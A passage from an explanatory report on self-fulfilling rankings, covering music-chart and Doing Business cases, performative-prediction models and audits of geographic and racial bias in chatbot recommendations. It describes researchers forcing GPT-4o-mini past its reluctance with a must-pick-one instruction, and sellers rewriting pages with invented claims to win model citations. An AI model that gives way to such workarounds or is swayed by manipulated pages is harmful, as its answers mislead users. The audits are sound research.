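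A second round of the experiment was closer to a ranking. The first round showed the songs in a 16-by-3 grid, in a random order for each visitor, while the second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Inequality and unpredictability both rose further. The column layout, as well as the sorting, may have contributed to this, because people probably read a column from the top more consistently than they read a grid.

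### What happened when the chart was false

Publishing a false list and seeing whether it becomes accurate is a stricter test of the self-fulfilling prophecy than publishing true counts. Salganik and Watts (2008) ran this test with 12,207 participants in *Leading the Herd Astray*. They used early visitors' downloads to rank songs by popularity, then reversed the ranking for some later visitors, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most popular and the most downloaded song appeared last.

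In most cases, songs that the chart falsely showed as popular became popular, and songs it falsely showed as unpopular lost their audience. But the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order, partly because the very best songs climbed back over time. The false chart also reduced total downloads, perhaps because people who started at the top heard the weakest songs and gave up.

Whether a good song recovers depends on how many listeners ignore the chart. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that if enough people choose the best option over the popular one, their choices give later people a reason to do the same. Suppose there are only two songs, and the worse one leads because of a false download count. If 60% of listeners ignore the chart and nine in ten of them prefer the better song, it gets 54% of new downloads even if everyone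 else copies the leader, so it eventually overtakes the worse song. If only 40% ignore the chart, the better song gets 36% and falls further behind.

People may also correct unfair criticism more readily than unfair praise. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, added arbitrary positive or negative votes to comments on a social news website. Other users cancelled out the negative votes, but an added positive vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. The effect varied by topic, and users on this site already tended to vote comments up, so the asymmetry may not hold everywhere.

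Songs and comments are also unusually easy to judge. A listener can tell in three minutes whether the chart was wrong about a song, and can then try another for free. Someone who chooses a university or moves to a city takes years to find out, and seldom tries a second one for comparison. False rankings of universities and cities therefore probably last longer than false rankings of songs, but no experiment has tested this by inverting a list of universities.

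### Governments that wanted to climb

The World Bank published *Doing Business* as a guide to the rules that small and medium firms face, such as the steps required to register a company. The first edition, for 2004, covered 133 countries with 5 indicators, and later ones covered 190 countries with 12, according to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. The Bank combined ten of the 12 indicators into a single ranking of countries by ease of doing business. Other organisations then used the data in their own indices, including the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index.

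*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) argues that the ranking gave the Bank influence over how countries regulate business, even though it had no authority over them. The paper found that the ranking dominated competing measures of the business climate. From media coverage and data on regulation, it concluded that governments changed their rules in response to being ranked in public. It also examined India, where several government agencies worked together on the country's position in the ranking.

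This evidence is weaker than the evidence on restaurants. A government that already intended to cut red tape would do so, rise in the ranking and credit the ranking, because citing an international scoreboard helps it argue against opponents at home. There is no equivalent of Yelp's rounding to distinguish that government from one that acted because of its rank. But Doshi and colleagues did test part of the process in a survey experiment with professional investors, which showed that the ranking shaped how they saw the opportunities in a country. Governments that think investors read the list are therefore at least partly right. However, the survey measured opinions, and an investor who thinks better of a country may still not invest there.

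Rewriting a rule can improve a country's score whether or not officials follow the new rule, so even a real reform may change less than the ranking suggests. A score can also improve without any reform if someone alters the data. The World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020), issued in August, said that people had reported irregular changes to the data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. Khusoko's *World Bank Discontinues Ease of Doing Business Report* (2021) reports that the changes affected China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The 2018 edition had given China 65.3 points and 78th place, much the same as the year before, but with the correct data it would have come 85th.

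On 16 September 2021 the Bank's board released an outside investigation of the affair, and on the same day World Bank (2021) announced the end of *Doing Business*. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) describes how national governments pressured people inside the Bank, who in turn pressured the researchers compiling the report into changing their findings. Law schools had manipulated figures they produced themselves, such as class sizes and employment counts, whereas this manipulation took place inside the organisation that published the ranking, which had to deal with the same governments in its other business.

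The scandal is weak evidence on whether the ranking affected investment, because governments may fight hard over a number that hardly anyone else uses. It does show that some governments cared about a difference of a few places in the list, and that readers of a ranking rely partly on the publisher's independence.

### Salience, visible order and shared knowledge

Three features could explain why these lists had the effects they did, and the evidence for them is uneven.

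The evidence for *salience* is the strongest. Luca and Smith define it as "the simplicity of determining a given college's ranking", as quoted in *Rethinking National University Rankings*. Their alphabetical lists gave readers the information to calculate each college's rank, but nobody seems to have done so. Yelp users behave in the same way. The site shows individual reviews as well as rounded stars, so anyone could find out that two restaurants on either side of the 3.75 cutoff are nearly identical, even though one shows 3.5 stars and the other 4. If people did, the jump at 3.75 would disappear. In both cases people used the figure that took the least effort, although better information was easily available and, for college applicants, the decision was among the most expensive of their lives.

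The visible *order* of a list also has an effect, because it determines what people look at first. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the music data and separated two decisions, whether to listen to a song and whether to download it afterwards. Popularity affected only the first. A high position therefore brought a song more listeners, partly because of its place on the page, but didn't make those listeners more likely to download it. This also helps explain how the best songs could recover from the bottom of a false chart, since an unusually large share of the few people who tried them went on to download them.

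This mechanism would work equally well if each person received a private list, as long as the same songs tended to be near the top, so it is the most relevant of the three to chatbots. How finely a list ranks its items also matters. Sauder and Lancaster found that a difference of ten places among the numbered law schools brought about as many extra applications as the difference between the bottom tier and the top one. They found no significant difference in applications between the three lower tiers, where schools had no numbers.

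The third feature is *shared knowledge*, meaning that readers know other people have read the same list. Private advice lacks it, and none of these experiments isolates its effect. The music listeners were anonymous and had nothing to gain from agreeing with each other. Krumme and colleagues conclude that the listeners used the download counts as information about the songs and that the counts did not pressure them to conform.

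The closest evidence is in *The Power of Attention*, which examines what happened when U.S. News began to include public colleges in its rankings for reasons unrelated to the colleges themselves. State governments increased their funding per student by 3.4 to 6.8%. Legislators may have been responding to citizens, whose attention the ranking had drawn to the quality of their public colleges. This explanation fits the data better than the alternative, that the ranking provided new information about the colleges. A private list could not produce this response, which depends on legislators reacting to other readers of the list. Stake and Alexeev found no such response among employers, the group applicants worry about most, so some applicants may be paying for prestige that employers do not reward.

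## Mathematical models of predictions that change their subject

Some of the false leads in Salganik and Watts's inverted music chart lasted, while others faded. Mathematical models help explain why, and modellers can use them to trace a feedback loop through any number of rounds. But the models can't show that people follow advice or that websites adapt to it, because modellers assume both.

### Forecasts that come true once published

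In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority and so change the outcome. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe in *Performative Prediction*, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 by showing that at least one forecast will remain correct after it is published, provided that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. For example, suppose some voters like to back a winner, so that a candidate's share of the vote is 0.3 + 0.5 × the published forecast. A forecast of 50% would produce a vote of 55%, but a forecast of 60% would be correct.

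An accurate forecast may not exist if people's response to forecasts is discontinuous. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least one half, and all of them take it when the chance is lower. Every forecast is then wrong, and a forecaster who corrects the forecast each day to match the last outcome will alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

### Performative prediction

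Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about, so the term covers self-defeating forecasts as well as self-fulfilling prophecies. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed source. In their framework the source depends on the model in use. Let *θ* stand for the model's adjustable numbers, *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that appears once people have reacted to that model, and ℓ(*z*; *θ*) for the model's error on one piece of data, *z*. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data that it helps to bring about:

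PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which means judging every model on the data that it would itself produce:

*θ*(optimal) = the *θ* that minimises E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this one has produced:

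*θ*(stable) = the *θ* that minimises E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*(stable))

A developer can check a model's stability by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is harder to check because it depends on how people would react to unreleased models.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but a video website with invented numbers is easier to follow. Suppose 70% of visitors would watch a certain video, but the site displays videos more prominently when it expects them to do well. Each percentage point of forecast above 50% adds 0.2 points to the share who watch. A forecast of 70% leads to 74% watching. The site retrains and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% watch. The forecast soon settles at 75%, the stable forecast, which matches the result exactly. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 83.3%. It is too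 high, since only 76.7% then watch, yet its error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast. Its error is lower because it leads more people to make the same choice, which makes their behavior easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which means fitting the data as they are.

Retraining settles down if people don't react too strongly. Let *ε* measure how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. Two more numbers describe the error function. A large *γ* means that it curves sharply, so the data point clearly to one best model, and *β* limits how fast its slope can change as the data or the model change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

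*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. In the video example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time. If people react more strongly than the condition allows, retraining may never converge.

The same paper shows that stable and optimal models lie close together when *ε* is small and the error function is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that in general they can be far apart. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a developer can always find predictions that match the outcomes they cause, but that such predictions can explain none of the variation in those outcomes and can have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose a school tells pupils their chance of passing, and each pupil works just hard enough to have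 that chance. If the school tells all of them 50%, half will pass. The forecast is correct on average, and more data won't show otherwise, but it doesn't distinguish the pupils who will pass from those who will fail. A forecast of 95% would also have come true, with far smaller errors and more pupils passing. Even an optimal model may not be good for the people whose outcomes it predicts, unless the developer has built their interests into the error function.

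A company may also misjudge its model because it can observe only its existing users. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that affect both an app's existing users and the wider population. In the worst case, existing users fulfil the predictions while the population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate to the company.

These results don't apply directly to ChatGPT, because its developer doesn't train it to predict where people will move and then correct it when they move elsewhere. Its recommendations can influence its later answers mainly through what people write about the places it recommends.

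### Two cities and one chatbot

The following example is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. Two cities, A and B, are equally good. Let *x* be A's share of the attention that people give to the two. A chatbot learns from this attention and exaggerates it, so that it names A with probability

*m*(*x*) = *x*² / (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²)

If A has 55% of the attention, the chatbot names it about 60% of the time. A fraction *a* of newcomers follow the chatbot and the rest split evenly, so in the next round

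next *x* = *a* · *m*(*x*) + (1 − *a*)/2

Suppose A starts with 55% by accident:

| Round | A's share if 30% follow (*a* = 0.3) | A's share if 80% follow (*a* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 53.0% | 57.9% |
| 2 | 51.8% | 62.4% |
| 3 | 51.1% | 68.6% |
| 5 | 50.4% | 82.9% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 88.6% |
| Long run | 50.0% | 88.7% |

If 80% follow, the chatbot ends up naming A in about 98% of its answers, although the cities are equally good. If A had started at 45%, the chatbot would have ended up naming B in about 98% of its answers.

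The threshold is *a* = 0.5. Let *u* be A's lead over an even split, which is 0.05 at the start. The rule then becomes

next *u* = 2*au* / (1 + 4*u*²)

While the lead is small, each round multiplies it by about 2*a*, where *a* is the share of newcomers who follow the chatbot. The lead therefore grows if more than half of them follow it and shrinks otherwise.

That threshold depends heavily on how much the chatbot exaggerates. If it named A in proportion to A's share of attention, the lead would shrink as long as anyone ignored the chatbot. If the formula used cubes instead of squares, the threshold would fall to one third. A researcher could estimate how much a real chatbot exaggerates by comparing a city's visibility share with its share of what people write.

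The example also replaces all the attention in every round. If it replaced only a tenth each time, the threshold would be the same but the lead would grow much more slowly. Adding more chatbots makes no difference if they all learn from the same attention and exaggerate it equally. The example leaves out rising house prices, which would work against the leader because some newcomers would choose the cheaper city.

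It also leaves out quality. Suppose B is the better city, and 60% of newcomers who ignore the chatbot choose B. If 30% of newcomers follow the chatbot, B overtakes A in the first round and A ends with about 35%. If 80% follow it, A keeps its accidental lead and ends with about 86%.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about quality. He assumes that people's response to an item is partly due to something the model can't influence, such as the item's quality, and partly due to the model's own score for it. With a penalty *δ* that discourages large scores, retraining gives

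next score = (*α* × quality + *β* × current score) / (1 + *δ*)

Here *α* is the strength of quality's effect and *β* the strength of the model's effect (a different *β* from the one above). Hardt proves that the starting scores stop mattering if the size of *β* is less than 1 + *δ*. Suppose two cities have qualities of 3 and 2, but the model starts them at scores of 2 and 10. With *α* = 1, *β* = 0.5 and no penalty (*δ* = 0), the scores become 4 and 7, then 5 and 5.5, then 5.5 and 4.75. The better city is now ahead, and the scores approach 6 and 4. If *β* were 1.5, the scores would grow without limit with no penalty, but a penalty of 1 would bring them to the same 6 and 4.

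The two examples give different results because Hardt's basic model feeds back each point of score at the same rate, while the chatbot in the two-city example turns a small lead in attention into a larger lead in recommendations. Hardt's result that the final order matches quality also requires equally strong feedback for every item. Suppose *β* is 0.2 for the city of quality 3 and 0.5 for the city of quality 2, perhaps because people write more about the second city when a model recommends it. The scores then settle at 3.75 and 4, so the lower-quality city stays ahead.

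### Measuring how far a platform can steer people

The fraction *a* stands for something researchers can measure. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a platform's performative power as the most it could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Let *z*₀(*q*) be what person *q* does now and *z*₁(*q*) what they would do under a different algorithm. Performative power is the largest average value of |*z*₀(*q*) − *z*₁(*q*)| across people that any alternative algorithm could produce. This definition is practical in competition cases because nobody has to settle which market the platform belongs to.

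Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much the position of a result matters in web search. The European Commission's 2017 case against Google, which it fined €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, depended partly on this question. The researchers couldn't change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that changed what participants saw. Each time someone searched, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random and revealed the results. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. Some arrangements kept the normal order, while others swapped two results or hid the advertisements and shopping boxes.

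Over five months, 85 people made 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google. The top result got 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second. Moving it to third place reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and adding advertisements and boxes above it cut its clicks by 66%.

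This is strong evidence that order changes clicks, because the study was randomised and the pages behind the links stayed the same. The researchers recruited people they knew and trusted, so the figures may differ for the public. However, the Commission had found an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the UK. The researchers tested only small changes, so the figures are a lower bound on how much Google could shift clicks.

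In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks. Clicks would therefore seem to confirm almost any order a search engine used, which makes these rankings close to performatively stable. But Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there. Comparing different items in the same position can reveal a difference in quality that raw click counts hide.

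These figures don't give a value of *a* for chatbots, because moving house takes far longer than clicking a link, and a chatbot may name three cities with reasons where a search engine shows ten links. *Performative Power* suggests what should make *a* larger or smaller. In its theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, competitors and other options reduce that power, and the ability to personalise increases it. Personalisation may therefore make each user more likely to follow the advice, even as it weakens a city's shared standing.

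### Many deciders and one algorithm

If many people use the same chatbot, they may share its mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it is more accurate than any evaluator it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

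Suppose the algorithm underrates an excellent candidate. If both firms use it, both are likely to pass her over, but she gets another chance if the second firm makes its own ranking. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the firms' evaluators, losing that second chance can outweigh the gain in accuracy. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and together they hire worse people than before.

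The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better, on average, than that list's second choice. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. One common model of ranking errors always meets both conditions. In another, the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In some cases with 15 candidates, firms do better by sharing.

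The losses in their numerical examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another, three firms choose from four candidates, and each firm gets an average quality of 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that several algorithms give better information than one shared algorithm that is only as good as each of them. A shared algorithm that is much better than the alternatives may therefore be the better choice, even though its users make the same mistakes.

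The mechanism applies to chatbots only where one person's choice makes the option unavailable to others. Two employers who ask a chatbot to rank the same applicants can't both hire the top one, but two families who ask where to live can both move to Raleigh. Random variation in the replies should also reduce the harm somewhat, because the second employer may get a different list.

### Gaming and real improvement

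So far the cities and job applicants have done nothing to improve their chances. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, let them respond. Their example starts from a finding that pupils do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school chose pupils by the number of books their parents own, parents would soon fill their attics with books that nobody reads.

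"Strategic Classification" describes classification as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant sees the rule and changes his features if acceptance is worth more to him than the money or effort the change takes. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so it has to choose a rule that takes their changes into account.

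Suppose the school wants to accept families with at least 50 books, and any family will buy up to 30 more to get in. With a cutoff of 50, families with only 20 books can also get in by buying 30. If the school raises the cutoff to 80, a family with 50 books buys 30 and qualifies, while a family with 49 would need 31 and doesn't try. The school now accepts exactly the families it wanted, but those with 50 to 79 books have to buy more to get in, which they would not have needed to do with a cutoff of 50.

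The model assumes that buying books doesn't help the child. In the notation of performative prediction, the features change but the true outcome stays the same, so the purchase is gaming. If the child read the books and did better at school, the same purchase would be a real improvement. A count of books can't distinguish these cases, so the outcome has to be measured separately. Law schools faced the same choice when they could raise their employment figures either by teaching better or by hiring their own graduates before the count.

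Unlike Jury, a chatbot company doesn't publish its rule, but Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy gives limited protection, because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. A business does this when it asks a chatbot the same question hundreds of times.

### Websites competing for a place in the answer

Models of generative search need a further distinction, because a website can improve its page without improving what it sells. Xu, Guo and Xiong's *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (2026) separates a page's quality, meaning content that is useful to readers, from its manipulation, meaning features that only attract citations. In the model, the platform penalises manipulation. If higher-quality pages also tend to be more manipulated, the penalty removes useful content too, so the platform does best to weaken it. Above a certain correlation between quality and manipulation,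 it does best with no penalty.

Xu and colleagues also ran the contest with real language models. A tool rewrote shopping pages to win citations, the platform warned its model about manipulation, and both sides adapted over five rounds. The pages accumulated invented details and unsupported claims, and the model's answers became less useful than they would have been without the rewriting. The experiment tests how the models behave under rules the researchers chose. Real sellers may stop sooner for fear of losing customers or breaking the law.

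Their remedy rewards facts as well as penalising tricks. A page selling earbuds gets credit for making the battery life, sweat resistance and weight easier to find, but not for calling the earbuds "industry-leading". This beat the best existing defence by an average of 12.1 percentage points on the researchers' combined score. But a fact counts as supported if it appeared in the original page, so a seller who lied from the start could still get credit. A clearer page may also win more customers for earbuds that haven't improved.

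In *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a contest ever ends. They represent each page as a point in space, and the platform's answer as a blend of its own knowledge and the pages closest to the question. A publisher gains from citations and loses by moving away from what it originally wanted to write. If the page closest to the answer gets all the credit, a publisher can take everything from a rival with a tiny change, which gives the rival a reason to change its page too. In simulations with five publishers, most of these contests were still going after 1,000 steps. The contests settled when the platform used all five pages and divided the credit so that a page's share rose gradually with its closeness to the answer.

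Most generative search uses only a few of the many pages available. The researchers prove that the contest may then never settle, even under the rule for dividing credit that guarantees stability when the platform uses every page. A chatbot's recommendations could therefore keep changing even if the model and the quality of the cities or products stay the same. Readers might not be worse off, since in many of the simulations the unstable winner-takes-all rule gave more relevant answers than the stable rules did.

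Publishers may also withhold their work. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025) models creators who decide how good to make their content and how much of it to share with an AI that competes with them for visitors. The AI's quality depends on what they share, so the platform that runs it has a reason to pay them. If it doesn't pay enough, a local newspaper might block the crawlers, and chatbots would then describe the town using the remaining pages, including promotional ones.

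## Asking a model to rank cities and countries

The chatbot in the two-city example favoured whichever city had slightly more attention. Researchers can test whether real models favour some places with an audit, in which they ask a model many prepared questions and count the answers. The largest such audit covers countries, cities and neighbourhoods, and the press has turned its results into something close to a published ranking.

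### Twenty million forced choices

ChatGPT usually declines to say where people are laziest. In *The silicon gaze*, published in January 2026, Kerche, Zook and Graham got around this by asking the model to compare two places, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and telling it in a separate instruction that it had to pick one. Between March and May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, 20.3 million of these questions. They used OpenAI's interface for programmers (the API), not the ChatGPT app.

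The audit covered 197 countries, the states of the US and Brazil, 91 American cities, 79 British ones, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. It compared them on 311 attributes, including safety, bread, "vibes" and how people smell. The model compared each pair of places of the same kind twice, with the names in opposite orders, because in early tests it always chose the first name for some questions. For the 91 American cities, that makes 91 × 90 = 8,190 questions per attribute.

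A place gained a point if the model chose it in both orders and lost a point if the model rejected it in both. A split decision gave neither place anything. Suppose the question is which city is friendlier, and the model gives these invented answers:

| Pair | Answer in the order shown | Answer in reverse order | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, Boston | Austin | Austin | Austin +1, Boston −1 |
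| Austin, Chicago | Austin | Chicago | 0 each |
| Boston, Chicago | Chicago | Chicago | Chicago +1, Boston −1 |

Austin and Chicago tie for first place with 1 point each, and Boston comes last with −2. With 91 cities, the highest possible score is 90. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are annoying, but we have the best sandwiches and iconic branding* (2026) reports a score of 90 for Philadelphia's sandwiches, which would mean the model chose the city over all 90 others in both orders.

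### How much the scores can tell

When Kerche and colleagues repeated a question, they got the same answer 97% of the time. That makes the ranking very stable for this model, but it doesn't mean that the model strongly favours the winners. The researchers had set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0.1. If the model would otherwise choose city A with probability *p*, a temperature of *T* changes this to

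*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

This is the formula from the two-city example, with tenth powers instead of squares. A model that leans towards A by 55% to 45% chooses it about 88% of the time, and one that leans 60% to 40% chooses it about 98%. A perfect score for sandwiches could therefore come from 90 modest leanings. The scores show which way the model leans, but not how often a city would come up in ordinary conversation.

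The researchers also asked both GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced model, which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly. About 3% of the choices differed. But they compared the models on only this question, which laws and opinion polls help to settle. The two models might agree less about which country has better bread or better vibes.

The model's choices were not always *transitive*. It could choose A over B and B over C, but then C over A, so the researchers had to ask about every pair rather than infer some results from others. The three places in such a cycle would each score zero, just like three places that the model couldn't tell apart.

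About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in ties or refusals. These were most common when the question was insulting, such as which country has uglier or more stupid people, and least common for topics such as safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from training in which people rate a model's answers and mark down offensive ones. The country rankings on insulting questions, which are the most likely to make headlines, are therefore based on the fewest clear answers.

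Another useful check is to ask a question and its opposite. According to the Inquirer, Philadelphia scored 77 for "more discrimination" and −33 for "less discrimination". A fully consistent model would have produced 77 and −77. Both scores indicate more discrimination, but their size differed greatly with the wording.

### Five explanations for the maps

Kerche and colleagues sort the biases they see in the results into five kinds. The first, *availability bias*, comes from having more text about some places than others, especially in English. France ranks highest on the map of where people are more "artsy", while much of Africa, the Arabian Peninsula and Central Asia ranks low. China is only in the middle, despite thousands of years of art and literature. *Pattern bias* comes from which words tend to occur together. On the map of where people are "smarter", all the high-income countries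 are in the top group and Chad is last. The researchers think this reflects how often phrases like "smart Finns" appear online, since the model didn't consult any data on education.

*Averaging bias* occurs when a model reduces many sources to a single impression. The model ranks Iran first for poetry, probably because English texts about Persian culture so often mention Rumi and Hafez. *Trope bias* occurs when a model repeats clichés. It ranks Costa Rica best for "vibes" and North Korea worst, and Costa Rica's slogan "pura vida" appears throughout travel writing. *Proxy bias* occurs when a model replaces something hard to measure with something countable. The American states it ranks highest for happiness cluster on the Pacific coast and in New England, a pattern similar to that for income or life expectancy.

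Kerche and colleagues' maps show how the model ranked places, but their explanations for those rankings are interpretations. They acknowledge that they did not measure how closely the rankings follow income, life expectancy or the amount of text about each place. Their categories are also flexible enough to fit almost any map. For example, a shortage of text can explain both why some countries rank low for art and why Iran can rank high for poetry, since there is little else to outweigh one famous association. Counting what people have written about each country would help show which explanation applies.

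Proxy bias matters most for the study of rankings because a published ranking is a very convenient proxy. GPT-4o-mini ranked Mississippi as the state with the laziest people. Gizmodo's *Researchers Jailbreak ChatGPT to Find Out Which State Has the Laziest People* suggests that the model may have got this from a "Couch Potato Index" that the Washington Post published in 2015. The index used data such as hours of television watched, and it ranked southern states as the laziest. If so, a newspaper list was still affecting a model's answers ten years later. But the stereotype is much older than the index, and the model could have learned it from thousands of other texts.

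### Do ordinary users ever see this?

OpenAI's main objection is that making an old model pick one of two answers "doesn't reflect how ChatGPT is typically used," according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries*. The spokesperson also said that this test doesn't show how the company's newer models behave.

Kerche and colleagues reply that the API programmers use is a public way to access the model, so queries like theirs are part of how people collectively experience it. That is true of software that makes a model pick one option, but it doesn't answer the objection about people chatting in the app. The researchers concede that forced choices suppress ambiguity and nuance. Their better evidence comes from asking ChatGPT a single ordinary question, which country is the best in the world. It gave a long reply with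 several criteria and no overall winner, but every country it named was rich and most were Western.

Earlier research found the same tendency with less artificial prompts. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate places on qualities such as intelligence and work ethic, and richer areas received higher ratings. More realistic prompts produced consistent results. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) found that travel recommendations and stories also differed between places in ways that mirrored economic inequality. The models in both studies are several generations old.

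The best test of the objection uses newer models and ordinary requests. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models to recommend ten restaurants in each of 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They repeated the request for 320 invented users, who differed in age, income, sex and whether they were locals or visitors.

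On average, 31% of the restaurants that the models named didn't match any real one nearby, and 94% of the real ones were never recommended to any user. The second figure is high partly because lists of ten can't cover every restaurant within five kilometres of a dense neighbourhood. So the researchers also asked the models to choose ten from a fixed list of 100 real restaurants for each neighbourhood. The models then stopped inventing restaurants, but a given model still never recommended 41.5% of the real ones. If a model had chosen at random, the probability of missing a particular restaurant 320 times in a row would have been 0.9³²⁰, or practically zero.

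This result also bears on personalisation, the most serious reason to doubt that chatbots rank anything. The models adapted their advice to the user. People spent more than twice as much per visit at the restaurants recommended to the highest-income users as at those recommended to the lowest-income users. A gap of about $13 remained even when all users stated the same generous budget. But the models never recommended two fifths of the restaurants to any user.

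The models also tended to leave out the same restaurants. All five omitted 18.8% of those listed, compared with the 2.0% expected if their omissions were independent. If the models saw the 100 names in the same order each time, a tendency to choose from the top could explain part of this overlap, but not why restaurants with more Yelp reviews were more likely to be recommended. The number of reviews predicted recommendations about 14 times as strongly as the star rating did. A feedback loop could increase the advantage of heavily reviewed restaurants, because being recommended brings in more customers, who write more reviews.

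OpenAI's point about older models is partly right. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, the model in the silicon gaze audit, and OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Luna. The share of invented restaurants fell from 35% with GPT-4o-mini to 24% with GPT-6 Luna, but the share of real restaurants that never came up fell only from 98% to 91%. Letting GPT-6 Luna search the web didn't reliably help. Restaurants became less visible in three of the five cities, and the neighbourhoods with the most overlooked restaurants stayed largely the same.

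To estimate what this could do to business, Chen and colleagues assumed that a fraction *α* of restaurant visits would follow the models' recommendations:

change in visits = *α* × (share of recommendations − share of actual visits) × all visits in the neighbourhood

Suppose a restaurant gets 2% of a neighbourhood's 100,000 visits but 5% of the recommendations there. With *α* at 10%, it would gain 0.1 × 0.03 × 100,000 = 300 visits. In the study's simulation, the average independent restaurant gained about $14,000 a year and the average McDonald's lost about $42,000. These are projections, as the study did not test whether people go where the models recommend. The 10% is an assumption, like the fraction *a* in the two-city example.

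### Where to live, and for whom

Choosing a restaurant involves little money. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examined advice about where to buy a home, which is much closer to what a Best Places to Live list offers. The researchers asked seven models to recommend five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, New York or Los Angeles to a home buyer. The prompt described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or left race out. Some prompts added a preference, such as a short commute or a walkable area. The researchers asked each version 20 times, for 20,160 replies in all.

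The researchers were looking for *steering*, which means directing buyers to different areas because of their race and is illegal under American housing law. When the prompt stated only race, in every combination they tested, at least one model directed buyers towards areas with more people of their own race. Adding a preference usually increased the number of models that did so. White buyers consistently got majority-White areas, but the direction of the results for Hispanic buyers varied by city, and Houston was an exception to the general pattern for Black buyers.

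The models were already old when the study appeared, and newer ones may behave differently. The result still complicates comparison with a magazine list, which shows Black and White readers the same suburbs in the same order. If a chatbot gives them different suburbs, it could recommend a neighbourhood often to one group and rarely to the other. If its recommendations are self-fulfilling, they would then deepen segregation as well as favour some places over others. An audit that left out the user's race would miss these differences.

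### Other models, questions and languages

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Never tell an AI you're from Naples*, repeated the silicon gaze method on four models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3, a model from the French company Mistral, and two models from public research groups, France's Lucie and Poland's PLLuM. When asked where in Europe people are more intelligent, all four ranked Stockholm and Vienna at or near the top and Sofia, Marseille and Naples near the bottom. The French and Polish models showed no preference for French or Polish cities.

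The correlations between the four rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement. Kayser-Bril concludes that the models hardly differ. That fits the cities at the top and bottom, but with a correlation of 0.47, a city in the middle could easily rank high with one model and low with another.

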